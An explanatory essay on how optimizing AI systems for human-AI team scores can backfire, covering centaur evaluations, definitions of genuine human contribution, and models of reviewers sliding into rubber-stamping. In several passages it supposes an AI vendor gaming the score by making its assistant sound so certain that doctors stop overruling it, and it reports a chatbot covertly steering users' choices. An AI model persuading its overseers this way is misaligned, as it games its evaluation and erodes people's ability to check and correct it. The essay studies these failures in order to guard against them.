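# Goodhart failures when AI systems are optimized for human-AI team scores

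## What human-AI team scores are and why optimizing them can go wrong

A human-AI team score measures how well a person and an AI system perform a task together. Most AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score a model's answers without involving a person. Some researchers now argue for scoring the pair instead. They hope that developers who compete on team scores will build systems that help people do their work, whereas the usual benchmarks encourage systems that do the work in people's place. But a team score can rise even as the person contributes less. If a doctor approves every AI diagnosis without reading it, the team can still score well because the AI is accurate.

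### One task scored three ways

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 old cases whose correct diagnoses are on file. A doctor working without help gets 70 right, which is the human-alone score. An AI system working by itself gets 80 right, which is the AI-alone score. A second, equally able doctor goes through the same cases with the AI's suggestions on the screen, and together they get 78 right, which is the team score.

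Researchers calculate two quantities from these three scores. *Augmentation*, also called uplift, is the team score minus the human-alone score, here 78 − 70 = 8. *Synergy* is the team score minus the better of the two solo scores, here 78 − 80 = −2. The AI helped the doctor, but it would have got two more diagnoses right alone than the team did. This distinction follows a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess players and chess engines, points out that only a study with all three scores can demonstrate synergy. When no sensible AI-alone score exists, such as when the outcome is how much the person learned, a gain over the unaided human shows only augmentation.

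The team's score of 78 doesn't show how often the doctor helped or hurt. Suppose she corrected 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes but rejected 8 of its correct suggestions in other cases (80 + 6 − 8 = 78). A developer could raise the score by helping her find more of the mistakes, or by getting her to stop overruling the AI at all, which is probably easier. The team would then score 80. Augmentation would rise to 10 and synergy to zero, so neither measure would show that the doctor no longer contributes anything.

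Whether that is a failure depends on what the score was for. If the hospital wants only correct diagnoses, 80 is better than 78. But the people who propose team scores also want AI that leaves room for a genuine human contribution, meaning a difference that the person's own judgment, knowledge or aims make to the result. For that purpose the change is a loss, even though the score went up.

### Centaur evaluations

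In *Position: AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked machine learning researchers to use what they call centaur evaluations much more. In chess, a "centaur" is a human player paired with an engine. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page for the paper defines a centaur evaluation as a test in which a human and an AI solve a task together, with an explicit interface and an explicit scoring rule.

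A designer therefore has to choose the participants, the interface and the scoring. Choosing participants means deciding who takes part, with what training, and whether developers bring their own people, draw on a common pool of crowd workers or use simulated people. The interface determines what the person and the model can each see and do, and how they submit the answer. The scoring can cover only the outcome, or also the process and the resources the team used. Designers may also keep transcripts of the sessions to diagnose failures and to teach other people better ways of working.

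To compare models, the lab borrows the production function from economics, where it relates a firm's output to its capital and labor. For a model *i*,

Y = fᵢ(K, L),

where K is the computing budget, counted in tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), L is the number of minutes of human time, and Y is the team's performance. The three scores of the hospital example are all values of this one function: fᵢ(0, L) is the human alone, fᵢ(K, 0) the AI alone and fᵢ(K, L) the team. The lab recommends reporting all three, along with the uplift in both directions. In the example the AI lifts the doctor by 8 and the doctor lifts the AI by −2. Synergy is always the smaller of these two uplifts, since subtracting the better solo score leaves the smaller difference. The lab also asks for marginal values: how much performance changes with one more minute of human time (∂fᵢ/∂L) or one more token (∂fᵢ/∂K).

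These quantities would help identify some of the idle doctors. If the team does no better than the AI alone, and an extra minute of the doctor's time changes nothing, then she is probably not doing much. A leaderboard that ranked models by Y alone would hide this. But L measures time, not attention, so ten minutes of careful reading counts the same as ten minutes of clicking "approve". And if a scoring rule penalizes human time, every minute saved improves the score. When L reaches zero, the centaur evaluation becomes the AI-only test it was supposed to replace.

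The main argument for the proposal is that benchmarks steer development, because developers improve what they measure. Haupt argues on the project page that by measuring models on human tasks "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." Two more practical arguments are that strong models soon reach the top of exam-style benchmarks, which then no longer distinguish between them, and that a test without people can hardly show whether an explanation helps the person who has to act on it. However, tests with people are costly, recruitment is slow, results are harder to reproduce, and many machine learning teams lack experience with such experiments. The lab suggests running the tests through crowd work, comparisons inside deployed products and public competitions. Designers could open existing benchmarks to human-AI pairs, which is cheap, or build new tasks around the interaction,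 which should come closer to real work.

The abstract of the 2025 paper and the project page both treat the steering effect as a benefit, and neither discusses how a developer might game a team score. The lab lists its centaur evaluations as still in preparation, so nobody has yet seen how developers respond to them.

### A wider set of metrics

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for somewhat different reasons. They describe Haupt and Brynjolfsson as seeking an economy in which human labor stays relevant, and say that they themselves also expect team evaluation to foster helpful abilities in the AI, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. They want to keep solo tests, which they think measure something different.

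Their proposal goes well beyond a single performance number. The web version of the paper, *ai evaluation with humans*, sets out thirteen metrics along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Outcome quality, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Human-centric outcomes | Satisfaction, skill enhancement, cognitive load, trust calibration (relying on the AI when it deserves it), agency |
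| Collaborative fluency | Interaction efficiency, shared awareness, adaptability, error resilience |

Because testing with people is expensive, Kulveit and colleagues sort evaluation into three tiers. Standalone benchmarks screen for basic capability. Surrogates, such as models that imitate human collaborators, allow quick trials of a design at moderate cost. Tests with real participants come last, mainly for systems close to deployment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that current surrogates probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety, and so cannot replace tests with real participants.

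Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a first benchmark, in which participants would fix reported problems in open-source software under four conditions: human alone, AI alone, the two working simultaneously, and the two taking turns. The researchers would count the problems solved, record how often people rightly accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions, and test participants without the AI before and after the session. An AI developer could not do well on all of these measures by getting programmers to approve everything, which is an advantage over using a team score alone. But evaluators may select and weight the metrics to suit each kind of collaboration, so the results depend heavily on the weights. An evaluation that gave most of the weight to satisfaction and speed would do little to penalize a passive programmer.

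### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The standard example is schools that teach to the test. A *Goodhart failure* happens when optimizing a measure raises the measure but not what it is meant to represent.

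In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that optimizing a measure can go wrong. Kulveit and colleagues cite that paper to argue against benchmarks that pit AI against people, but it applies equally to the team benchmarks they would add.

- Regressional: a score is partly luck, so whoever picks the top scorer picks luck as well. If a hospital tries twenty assistants, each with a different group of doctors, the winner probably drew a strong group.
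- Extremal: a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the far end. With a mediocre AI, the best teams are those whose doctors catch errors; with an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the best teams may be those whose doctors never interfere.
- Causal: the measure and the aim move together, but pushing on the measure does not move the aim. Attentive doctors produce high team scores, yet a developer who raises the score by installing a stronger model has not made any doctor more attentive.
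- Adversarial: someone with other aims learns the rule and works to it. A vendor who knows that hospitals buy on team score trains its assistant to sound so certain that doctors give up overruling it.

The causal variant can occur without anyone acting in bad faith, and it may be the most common of the four in practice because AI developers already work to improve their models.

Haupt has since worked on the incentive problem more generally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model benchmarking as a game between a designer, who publishes a score, and a lab, which decides where to spend effort. They do not treat team scores, but the model extends to them easily. Suppose the score has a single component with weight v. The lab can raise it through several separate activities, and the cost of each grows with the square of the effort. The lab's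 best effort on activity *i* is then

aᵢ = v·Aᵢ / cᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the number of points that a unit of effort adds and cᵢ sets how expensive the effort is. What society values does not appear in the formula. It can affect the lab only through the designer's choice of weights. Now let one activity be making the AI more accurate by itself and the other be making it better at drawing on what the doctor knows. If both add the same number of points and accuracy costs a quarter as much, the lab puts four times as much effort into accuracy. The designer cannot correct this by raising v, because that scales up both efforts alike. It takes a second component that responds to the doctor's part in particular.

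The model has an awkward implication for any test with people in it. In the simplest case Haupt and colleagues derive the best weight for a component as

v* = xw / (x + rs),

where w is its value to society, x is how readily effort improves it, s is the noise in measuring it and r is the lab's aversion to risk. Noise shrinks the weight: when rs equals x, the component gets half the weight its social value would suggest. People differ in skill and motivation, which makes team scores noisy. So a designer who followed the formula would drift back toward solo tests, unless team performance were worth enough more to make up the difference.

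### Choosing by a score and training on it

How badly a measure fails depends a good deal on how hard someone optimizes it. In a summary for lay readers, Haupt and Brynjolfsson present team scores as a way to help people choose among finished products. Many people do a writing or coding task with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and their results are compared. A hospital that chooses this way may pick a poor assistant by chance, or pick the one its doctors approve most readily. But this is weak optimization, because the hospital chooses from a few systems and the test doesn't change any of them.

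In training, the developer instead uses the score to adjust the model, over thousands of rounds, toward whatever behavior scored higher. If doctors overrule the AI less when it writes in a certain tone, and overruling tends to lower the score, training can push the AI toward that tone even if no one at the company thought of it. Repeated selection lies somewhere in between, because a lab that tests every candidate release on human-AI teams and keeps the highest scorers is in effect training on the score, but more slowly.

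Kulveit and colleagues see part of this danger. They write that before optimizing against a signal taken from interaction logs, one needs to know that it measures what one claims. They do not think the problem blocks their program, because good team benchmarks would give people a reason to improve team performance. That reply seems too quick, because the same incentive leads people to optimize the benchmark score, which can make it a worse measure of team performance. Checking a signal beforehand shows only how it behaved in teams that nobody was optimizing yet.

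### What developers have optimized so far

Few AI systems have been optimized directly for a team score, and the clearest published cases are small. Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained agents for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share one score, by pairing them with a model that imitated human play. These agents did far better with real people than agents trained only with copies of themselves. Bansal and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, to maximize the expected benefit to a team in which a person either accepts the program's recommendation or solves the case without it. They found that the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for the team. Both results support the basic argument for team scores, but the training used simulated or assumed humans, and neither kind of system could try to persuade its partner.

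So far, work on language models has used team scores more to rank models than to train them. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models write guidance for a weaker worker on seven realistic work tasks, and compared this with having the same models do the tasks themselves. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best helper. On three, the worker did better with no guidance than with guidance from any model. This is good evidence that a model's ability to do a task differs from its ability to help with it, but there is a large reservation, because the worker was itself an AI model and a panel of AI models judged the output.

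People play a larger part in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 322 real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Expert freelancers break each job into 5 to 20 criteria and mark submissions pass or fail on each, whether an AI worked alone or with a human. Yi and colleagues store the written feedback so that researchers can later use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward outputs people rate highly. A benchmark that measures human-AI teams may therefore be easy to turn into training data.

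Some studies of dangerous capabilities test whether an AI helps a novice toward, say, a biological weapon. These studies also measure a human-AI team, as Kulveit and colleagues note, but the developer would like the score to be low, so any temptation to game it would be to push it down.

Most knowledge of Goodhart failures in human-AI teams therefore comes by analogy from two sources. One is models that developers trained on people's ratings or tuned for user satisfaction, where the reward depends on approval rather than the joint result. The other is experiments on people who review AI output, which involve no optimization. How well the analogy holds depends on how the team's success is judged. If the user judges the result, a team score is nearly the same target as user approval, so the evidence should transfer well. If the result is checked against an answer key, the team loses a point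 when the AI persuades the doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, so findings from approval-trained models are a weaker guide.

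## What counts as a genuine human contribution

Anyone who says that a team score has gone wrong needs a view of what the person should have added. "A difference that the person's own judgment, knowledge or aims make to the result" can mean several things. Four definitions cover most of them:

1. *Improvement*: a person contributes if the result would have been worse without this person.
2. *Difference*: a person contributes if the result would have been different without this person, whether or not it would have been worse.
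3. *Responsiveness*: a person contributes if the result answers to the person's reasons and aims, so that relevantly different reasons would have led to a correspondingly different result.
4. *Ownership*: a person contributes if he or she understands the result and the grounds for it, and can defend it when someone challenges it.

Improvement implies difference, because improving a result changes it. No other definition on the list implies another. A doctor who changes a diagnosis by hitting the wrong key has made a difference, and possibly an improvement, but the new diagnosis isn't based on her reasons. A doctor who agrees with the AI makes no difference, even if she would have overruled it had she disagreed. A medical student who studies the finished files may be able to defend every diagnosis without having influenced any of them.

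Comparing a team's results with and without a particular person also requires specifying who would replace them. Hardly any doctor improves results compared with an equally good colleague. For judging team scores, the more useful comparison is with someone who approves everything the AI suggests.

### The swap test

The swap test makes that comparison directly by replacing the person with a program that accepts everything the AI proposes and rerunning the same cases. In the hospital example, the program would score 80, while the doctor and the AI scored 78. The doctor's contribution is therefore −2 when measured by improvement, which here equals synergy. It is 14 cases when measured by difference, because she corrected six wrong suggestions and changed eight right ones to wrong answers.

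When the AI makes one suggestion per case, the test needs no extra runs, because the AI-alone results are the same as the results with a program in the person's place. Long conversations are harder to test because the program has to type something, and a language model may answer the same message differently each time. An experimenter would need to run the program several times to learn how much the results vary without a person before attributing any difference to the person.

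The test can't establish responsiveness or ownership. To check responsiveness, the experimenter should leave the doctor in place and change the reasons she has to consider, for example by giving her another lab result or telling her that the patient dreads surgery, and see whether the treatment plan changes. To check ownership, someone has to question the doctor, because a doctor who approves after careful thought leaves the same record as a program that approves automatically.

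### Meaningful human control

Ideas similar to both responsiveness and ownership appear in the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and many governments have called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what that phrase should mean. They argue that a human presence is not enough, because a person in the loop may lack the information or the options to affect what matters. They think even a real causal contribution may not be enough, for instance if the person doesn't understand what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

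The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently if they had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts. One of their examples is an image classifier that used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did well on the photographs it was given, but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a doctor and an AI working as a team might agree on all 100 cases even though nothing the doctor thinks affects the outcome.

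The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its abilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

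These conditions are in one respect too loose for judging a teammate, because they don't specify which human counts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. A diagnostic AI that faithfully followed national guidelines might be under meaningful human control even if the doctor using it contributed nothing.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss the related objection that if good reasons are reasons for everyone, a system that tracks good reasons isn't tracking any particular person's. They reply that many reasons belong to a role. For example, a research supervisor has reasons to protect time for her students that a stranger lacks. They acknowledge that this limits the account to cases where somebody has such a role. A doctor has such a role, and her reasons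 include whatever her patient has told her.

### Five hard cases

In the table, "without this person" means that the accepting program takes the person's place, except in the case of the person who states the goal, where it means that nobody does.

| Case | Improvement | Difference | Responsiveness | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, never finds an error | No | No | If she would have caught one | Probably |
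| Holds a veto, never needs it | No | No | If the veto would work | Often not |
| States the goal and does nothing more | Yes | Yes | For the goal, less for the details | Often not |
| Makes edits that worsen the work | No | Yes | If the edits serve her aims | Usually |
| Picks what the AI recommended, thinks the choice her own | No | No | Doubtful | Apparently |

Two reviewers might both read and approve every AI diagnosis, even though one would have noticed a mistake and the other takes in little of what they read. If the AI made no mistakes, their records are identical and the swap test shows no change for either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in the AI's output, since missing them is direct evidence of failing judgment. This would distinguish the two reviewers, at least for the kinds of error the tester plants.

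The unused veto is similar, except that its holder might not look at individual cases at all. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the bad version "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. As a remedy, it proposes checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection they need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds a more basic check of whether the button controls anything, because a click can record assent without affecting what the software does.

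According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a system fails the tracking condition if it runs autonomously and people can veto its actions only in an emergency. That seems too strict if the person set the terms beforehand. Baum and colleagues argue that people can control an AI agent by specifying its purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. An agent that never does anything its owner would veto may be behaving well because of those instructions. One can test this by changing the instructions and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. A veto can also work as a deterrent, if developers are more careful because they know someone might use it. Only an announced swap could reveal this effect, because developers wouldn't know to react to a secret one.

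The swap test doesn't work for the person who states the goal, because the accepting program has nothing to accept until someone makes a request. Measured by improvement and difference, this person arguably gets too much credit, since typing one sentence would earn credit for an entire book. Responsiveness allows for degrees. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to trace who introduced or influenced each requirement in 638 logged conversations between people and chatbots. People did 75 to 89 percent of the goal-shaping, and the models did 96 to 99 percent of the execution. But the models' share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific. In simulations where a model also played the user, vague instructions raised the assistant's share of the requirements from 31 to 70 percent. Someone who states a goal and leaves therefore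 probably hands over most of the smaller decisions, though simulated users are only a rough guide to real ones.

An AI system can also get the details right but miss the larger aim. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good local reason, such as a full calendar, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students. The agent responds to the head's immediate reasons but not to her more distant ones, such as her commitment to mentoring students.

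An edit that makes the work worse counts against a person if contribution is measured by improvement, and in her favor if it is measured by difference. Whether the edit is a genuine contribution depends on why she made it. If she misread a paragraph and broke it, the change serves none of her aims. If she cut the jokes because she wanted a sober text, and the graders like jokes, the result serves her aims but the score measures how well it serves someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly separate human control from the quality of the goals, allowing that a system may be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad ones.

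Perhaps the hardest case is the person who takes the AI's recommendation and believes the choice was her own. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people pick an e-book and secretly labeled a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When a search engine ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of participants chose one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2 percent did, and fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any steering. They were about as willing as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Because sponsorship was random, prior tastes can't explain the extra 39 points, and to that extent the choices followed the seller's aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly describe manipulated people as responsive to someone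 else's reasons rather than their own.

A person may accept good advice because she has weighed it and agrees with it. Responsiveness depends on whether she would have refused advice that went against her aims. Her own account is poor evidence of this. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with AI summaries and user reviews, the summaries often influenced participants who had marked them as unhelpful.

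This case also exposes a weakness in ownership as a criterion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the rejected response as if they had picked it. In 91 percent of those trials they didn't notice, and some went on to praise features that only the rejected response had. People can sincerely defend a choice they never made, so ownership has to mean more than justifying a choice when asked. At a minimum, the person's defense should hold up against objections, and they should be able to recognize when the result no longer fits that defense.

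### Whether contribution matters in itself

In the hospital example, insisting on the doctor's own judgment means that two patients don't get a correct diagnosis. Someone who cares about patients could reasonably say that the doctor's contribution has no value of its own, and that a score that sidelines the doctor is working as it should. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant supports this view. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes a journalist who said that without their intervention "the plant would have saved itself."

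One reply accepts that only results matter but denies that the test covers all of them. As Elish points out, designers can't program an automated system for every event, and most accidents are such "edge-cases". Suppose the doctor's interference leads to two fewer correct diagnoses per 100 ordinary patients. Suppose also that one further patient per 100 has a dangerous condition unlike anything in the test, which the AI misses, and that she catches half of these. Then she is worth having if catching one such condition matters more than four ordinary diagnoses. This reply still requires the human to improve results over all the cases the team will eventually meet, so she has to actually catch the rare ones often enough. In 2009 frozen speed sensors disconnected the autopilot of Air France Flight 447. The pilots failed to carry out a standard recovery from a stall, and all 228 people on board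 died. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mostly monitor systems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation leaves people least prepared for these rare events, so keeping a human to handle them may help very little.

Workers' economic bargaining power also depends on whether they improve the result. Kulveit and colleagues use economic theory to argue that technologies that complement workers tend to raise wages and employment, while technologies that replace them can lower wages, widen inequality and eventually disempower people. An employer has reason to pay for what a worker adds beyond what the AI does alone. If the AI does as well without them, workers earn nothing extra for understanding the output or having their preferences reflected in it. A law requiring a doctor's signature could also protect doctors' incomes, but it would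 do so whether or not they contributed. The argument gives society a reason to steer research toward AI that leaves people something to add, but it doesn't give an individual patient a reason to accept a worse diagnosis.

On the accountability view, someone must be able to answer for a decision, and to do that they must own it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, describes a scientist who reviews a paper by submitting a language model's objections, which he can't evaluate or defend. Ye would accept the review if the scientist had assessed the objections himself and agreed with them, even though the model wrote them. Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections.

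But ownership without responsiveness is a bad kind of accountability. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Headlines blamed human error for the Three Mile Island accident, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. But attention quickly turned to the safety driver, who was looking down and who, when Elish wrote, faced possible manslaughter charges. A hospital that keeps an idle doctor mainly to sign forms would create the same arrangement. So the accountability reply works only if the person has both ownership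 and enough responsiveness to have changed the outcome.

Only the appeal to agency answers the objection directly. On this view, it is good for people to shape what happens according to their own aims, even if the result is somewhat worse. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) comes close to this view by locating meaningful control partly "in the process of control itself". The appeal requires responsiveness, and its strength depends on whose aims are at stake. Patients have little reason to care whether a diagnosis expresses the doctor's judgment, as long as it is right, but they have good reason to care whether the treatment reflects their own wishes. If a woman is writing a eulogy for her father and an AI raises the score by cutting what she wanted to say, it has failed her, even if every mourner prefers the new version.

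## Why a team can settle into approving whatever the AI produces

A doctor who approves every AI diagnosis unread contributes nothing under any of the four definitions. This is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving AI output without a check that could have changed the decision. A small model of the team score shows how a team can end up rubber-stamping even with a conscientious doctor and an honest developer, as long as the AI is accurate enough and checking takes effort.

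### The acceptance model

Suppose the AI proposes one answer per case, and the person either accepts it or rejects it and works out an answer alone. The AI is right with probability p. The person accepts a correct answer with probability α and a wrong answer with probability β. After rejecting a correct answer, the person still gets the case right with probability h_c. After rejecting a wrong one, the person gets it right with probability h_w. The team can then be right in three ways:

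- The AI is right and the person accepts: pα.
- The AI is right, and the person rejects its answer but arrives at a correct one anyway: p(1 − α)h_c.
- The AI is wrong, and the person rejects its answer and finds the correct one: (1 − p)(1 − β)h_w.

Adding these gives the team score:

T = p[α + (1 − α)h_c] + (1 − p)(1 − β)h_w.

If the person accepts everything, α and β are both 1 and T = p, which is the AI-alone score.

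In the hospital example, p is 0.8. The doctor rejected 8 of the AI's 80 correct diagnoses and got all 8 wrong, so α = 0.9 and h_c = 0. She fixed 6 of the AI's 20 wrong diagnoses, so (1 − β)h_w = 0.3. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, as before.

The person improves on the AI only if she rescues more cases than she spoils. Rearranging the formula, this means

(1 − β)h_w / [(1 − α)(1 − h_c)] > p / (1 − p).

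The left side is how many times more likely she is to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. For the doctor it is 0.3/0.1 = 3. The right side is 4 when the AI is 80 percent accurate, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. So this doctor would improve on an AI that is less than 75 percent accurate and would lower the score of a more accurate one. She may well have *discernment*, meaning that she accepts correct output more often than incorrect output, but that alone doesn't ensure that she raises the team score. Whenever the left side is smaller than the right, a developer can raise the team score by getting her to accept everything, for instance through persuasion.

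### When checking stops paying

Now make the reviewer better than the doctor in one respect and suppose that she never rejects a correct answer (α = 1). A check catches a wrong answer with chance d = 1 − β. Let V be what a correct answer is worth to her, and c what a check costs her in time and effort, in the same units. The check changes the result only if the AI is wrong, she notices, and she then finds the right answer. So it pays only if

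(1 − p)·d·h_w·V > c.

If d = 0.5, h_w = 0.4, V = 100 and c = 3, a check is worth 20(1 − p), which exceeds c only when p is below 0.85.

| AI accuracy (p) | Worth of a check | Does she check? | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | Yes | 0.840 |
| 0.84 | 3.2 | Yes | 0.872 |
| 0.86 | 2.8 | No | 0.860 |
| 0.88 | 2.4 | No | 0.880 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | No | 0.950 |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 84 to 86 percent lowers the team's accuracy from 87.2 to 86 percent, because the reviewer stops checking and the team loses the 3.2 points her corrections added. The team doesn't get back to 87.2 percent until the AI reaches that accuracy by itself.

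The sudden drop depends on checking being all or nothing. Suppose instead that she can check a little or a lot, and that each extra minute catches a fixed fraction of the remaining mistakes. Her best policy is then to keep checking until the uncaught mistakes fall to a certain level, which doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. If she fixes every mistake she catches, the team score doesn't change as the AI improves, because she catches fewer mistakes by exactly the number the AI stops making. This continues until the AI's own error rate falls to that level. From then on she checks nothing, as in the all-or-nothing case, but the team score never drops along the way.

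Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, start from a different question and reach nearly the same formula. Their worker can also do the whole task by hand. She chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, and she makes no errors of judgment about the AI. They find that a tiny difference in how well she checks, or in how much effort her own work takes, can move her from doing everything herself to delegating everything. In their standard example, the worker would be right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, yet some workers still delegate without checking because it saves them so much work. When the AI is more accurate, more of the workers who are poor at checking do this, and their employer can end up with worse results than before it had any AI.

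Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got 44.7 percent of the cases fully right and the AI got 36.8 percent. Together they got 39.5 percent, in about a third less time. The fit implies that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues offer this as an illustration of how to estimate the model, and one clinician reading 38 cases is too small a sample to support more than that.

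The example also overestimates the reviewer by holding d, the share of mistakes she catches, fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, in a discussion of high-risk AI output, that inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Checking therefore becomes less valuable as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find and the reviewer finds a smaller fraction of them. If d fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the reviewer in the example would stop checking when the AI was only 75 percent accurate.

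### Why neither side has a reason to change

Approving the AI's work without reading it is an equilibrium once p exceeds 0.85, meaning that each party is doing the best it can given what the other does. When p is 0.86, checking lowers the reviewer's payoff by 3 and raises it by only 2.8, so she has no reason to start checking again.

The developer's strategy is just as stable. While the reviewer checks, a one-point rise in AI accuracy adds only 1 − d·h_w = 0.8 points to the team score, because she would have fixed some of those mistakes anyway. Making mistakes easier to spot also raises the score. Once she stops checking, each point of accuracy adds a full point, and making mistakes slightly easier to spot adds nothing. So the developer works on accuracy, which makes mistakes rarer and checking even less worthwhile.

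A larger change could break the pattern, at least near the threshold. If the developer of the 86 percent AI raised d from 0.50 to 0.54, a check would be worth just over 3, the reviewer would start reading again and the team score would jump to 0.89. But a developer who tried improvements of one or two hundredths would see no effect and might give up. Once the AI is 95 percent accurate, even a reviewer who caught every mistake would gain only 2 from a check that costs 3, so she would start reading again only if checking became cheaper or the stakes rose.

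Making checking easier may only delay the switch to unread approval. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly improved. In the model's terms, c fell and d stayed roughly the same. Halving c in the example would keep the reviewer checking until the AI reached 92.5 percent, after which she would approve its work unread. Her extra confidence might also lead her to overestimate how many errors she catches.

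Raising the stakes would keep her checking an AI that is 99 percent accurate only if V reached 1,500. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if workers' pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as AI errors become rare. Bastani and Cachon had earlier described a version of this problem. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes the problem for managers, and one response it lists is choosing a less reliable AI to keep people engaged.

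### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For a field experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. Recruiters earned about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

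His theory resembles the checking example, except that a person who makes the effort is always right. She always makes the effort with a useless AI and doesn't need to with a perfect one. In between, she sometimes trusts a wrong recommendation, so the team does worst with an AI of middling quality.

| AI | AI alone | Recruiter with AI | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
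| Weaker | About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger | About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

The paper is famous for finding that recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the stronger one. The evidence for this is less conclusive than HBS AI Institute's 2026 look back, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, suggests in calling the results "clear and striking". Accuracy differed by one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. The evidence is somewhat better on a 10-point measure that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The weaker AI's group was ahead by about 0.2 points on that measure, which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

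The result on effort is firmer. Recruiters took 11 seconds longer per application with the weaker AI than with the stronger one, and they followed its recommendations less often (53 percent versus 74 percent). But those with the stronger AI spent about as long as those with no AI. So the difference in effort seems more likely to come from a visibly flawed AI making people work harder than from a good one making them less attentive.

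Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more basic objection. The stronger AI would have scored 85 percent if the recruiters had accepted everything it recommended. Overruling it lowered their score by about 11 points, and overruling the near-perfect AI lowered it by about 15. Collins concludes that the recruiters, if anything, intervened too much, and that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the main result would replicate. The instructions for the two AIs differed in several phrases besides the accuracy figure (the company was "very pleased" with one and merely "pleased" with the other), so we can't tell which difference mattered.

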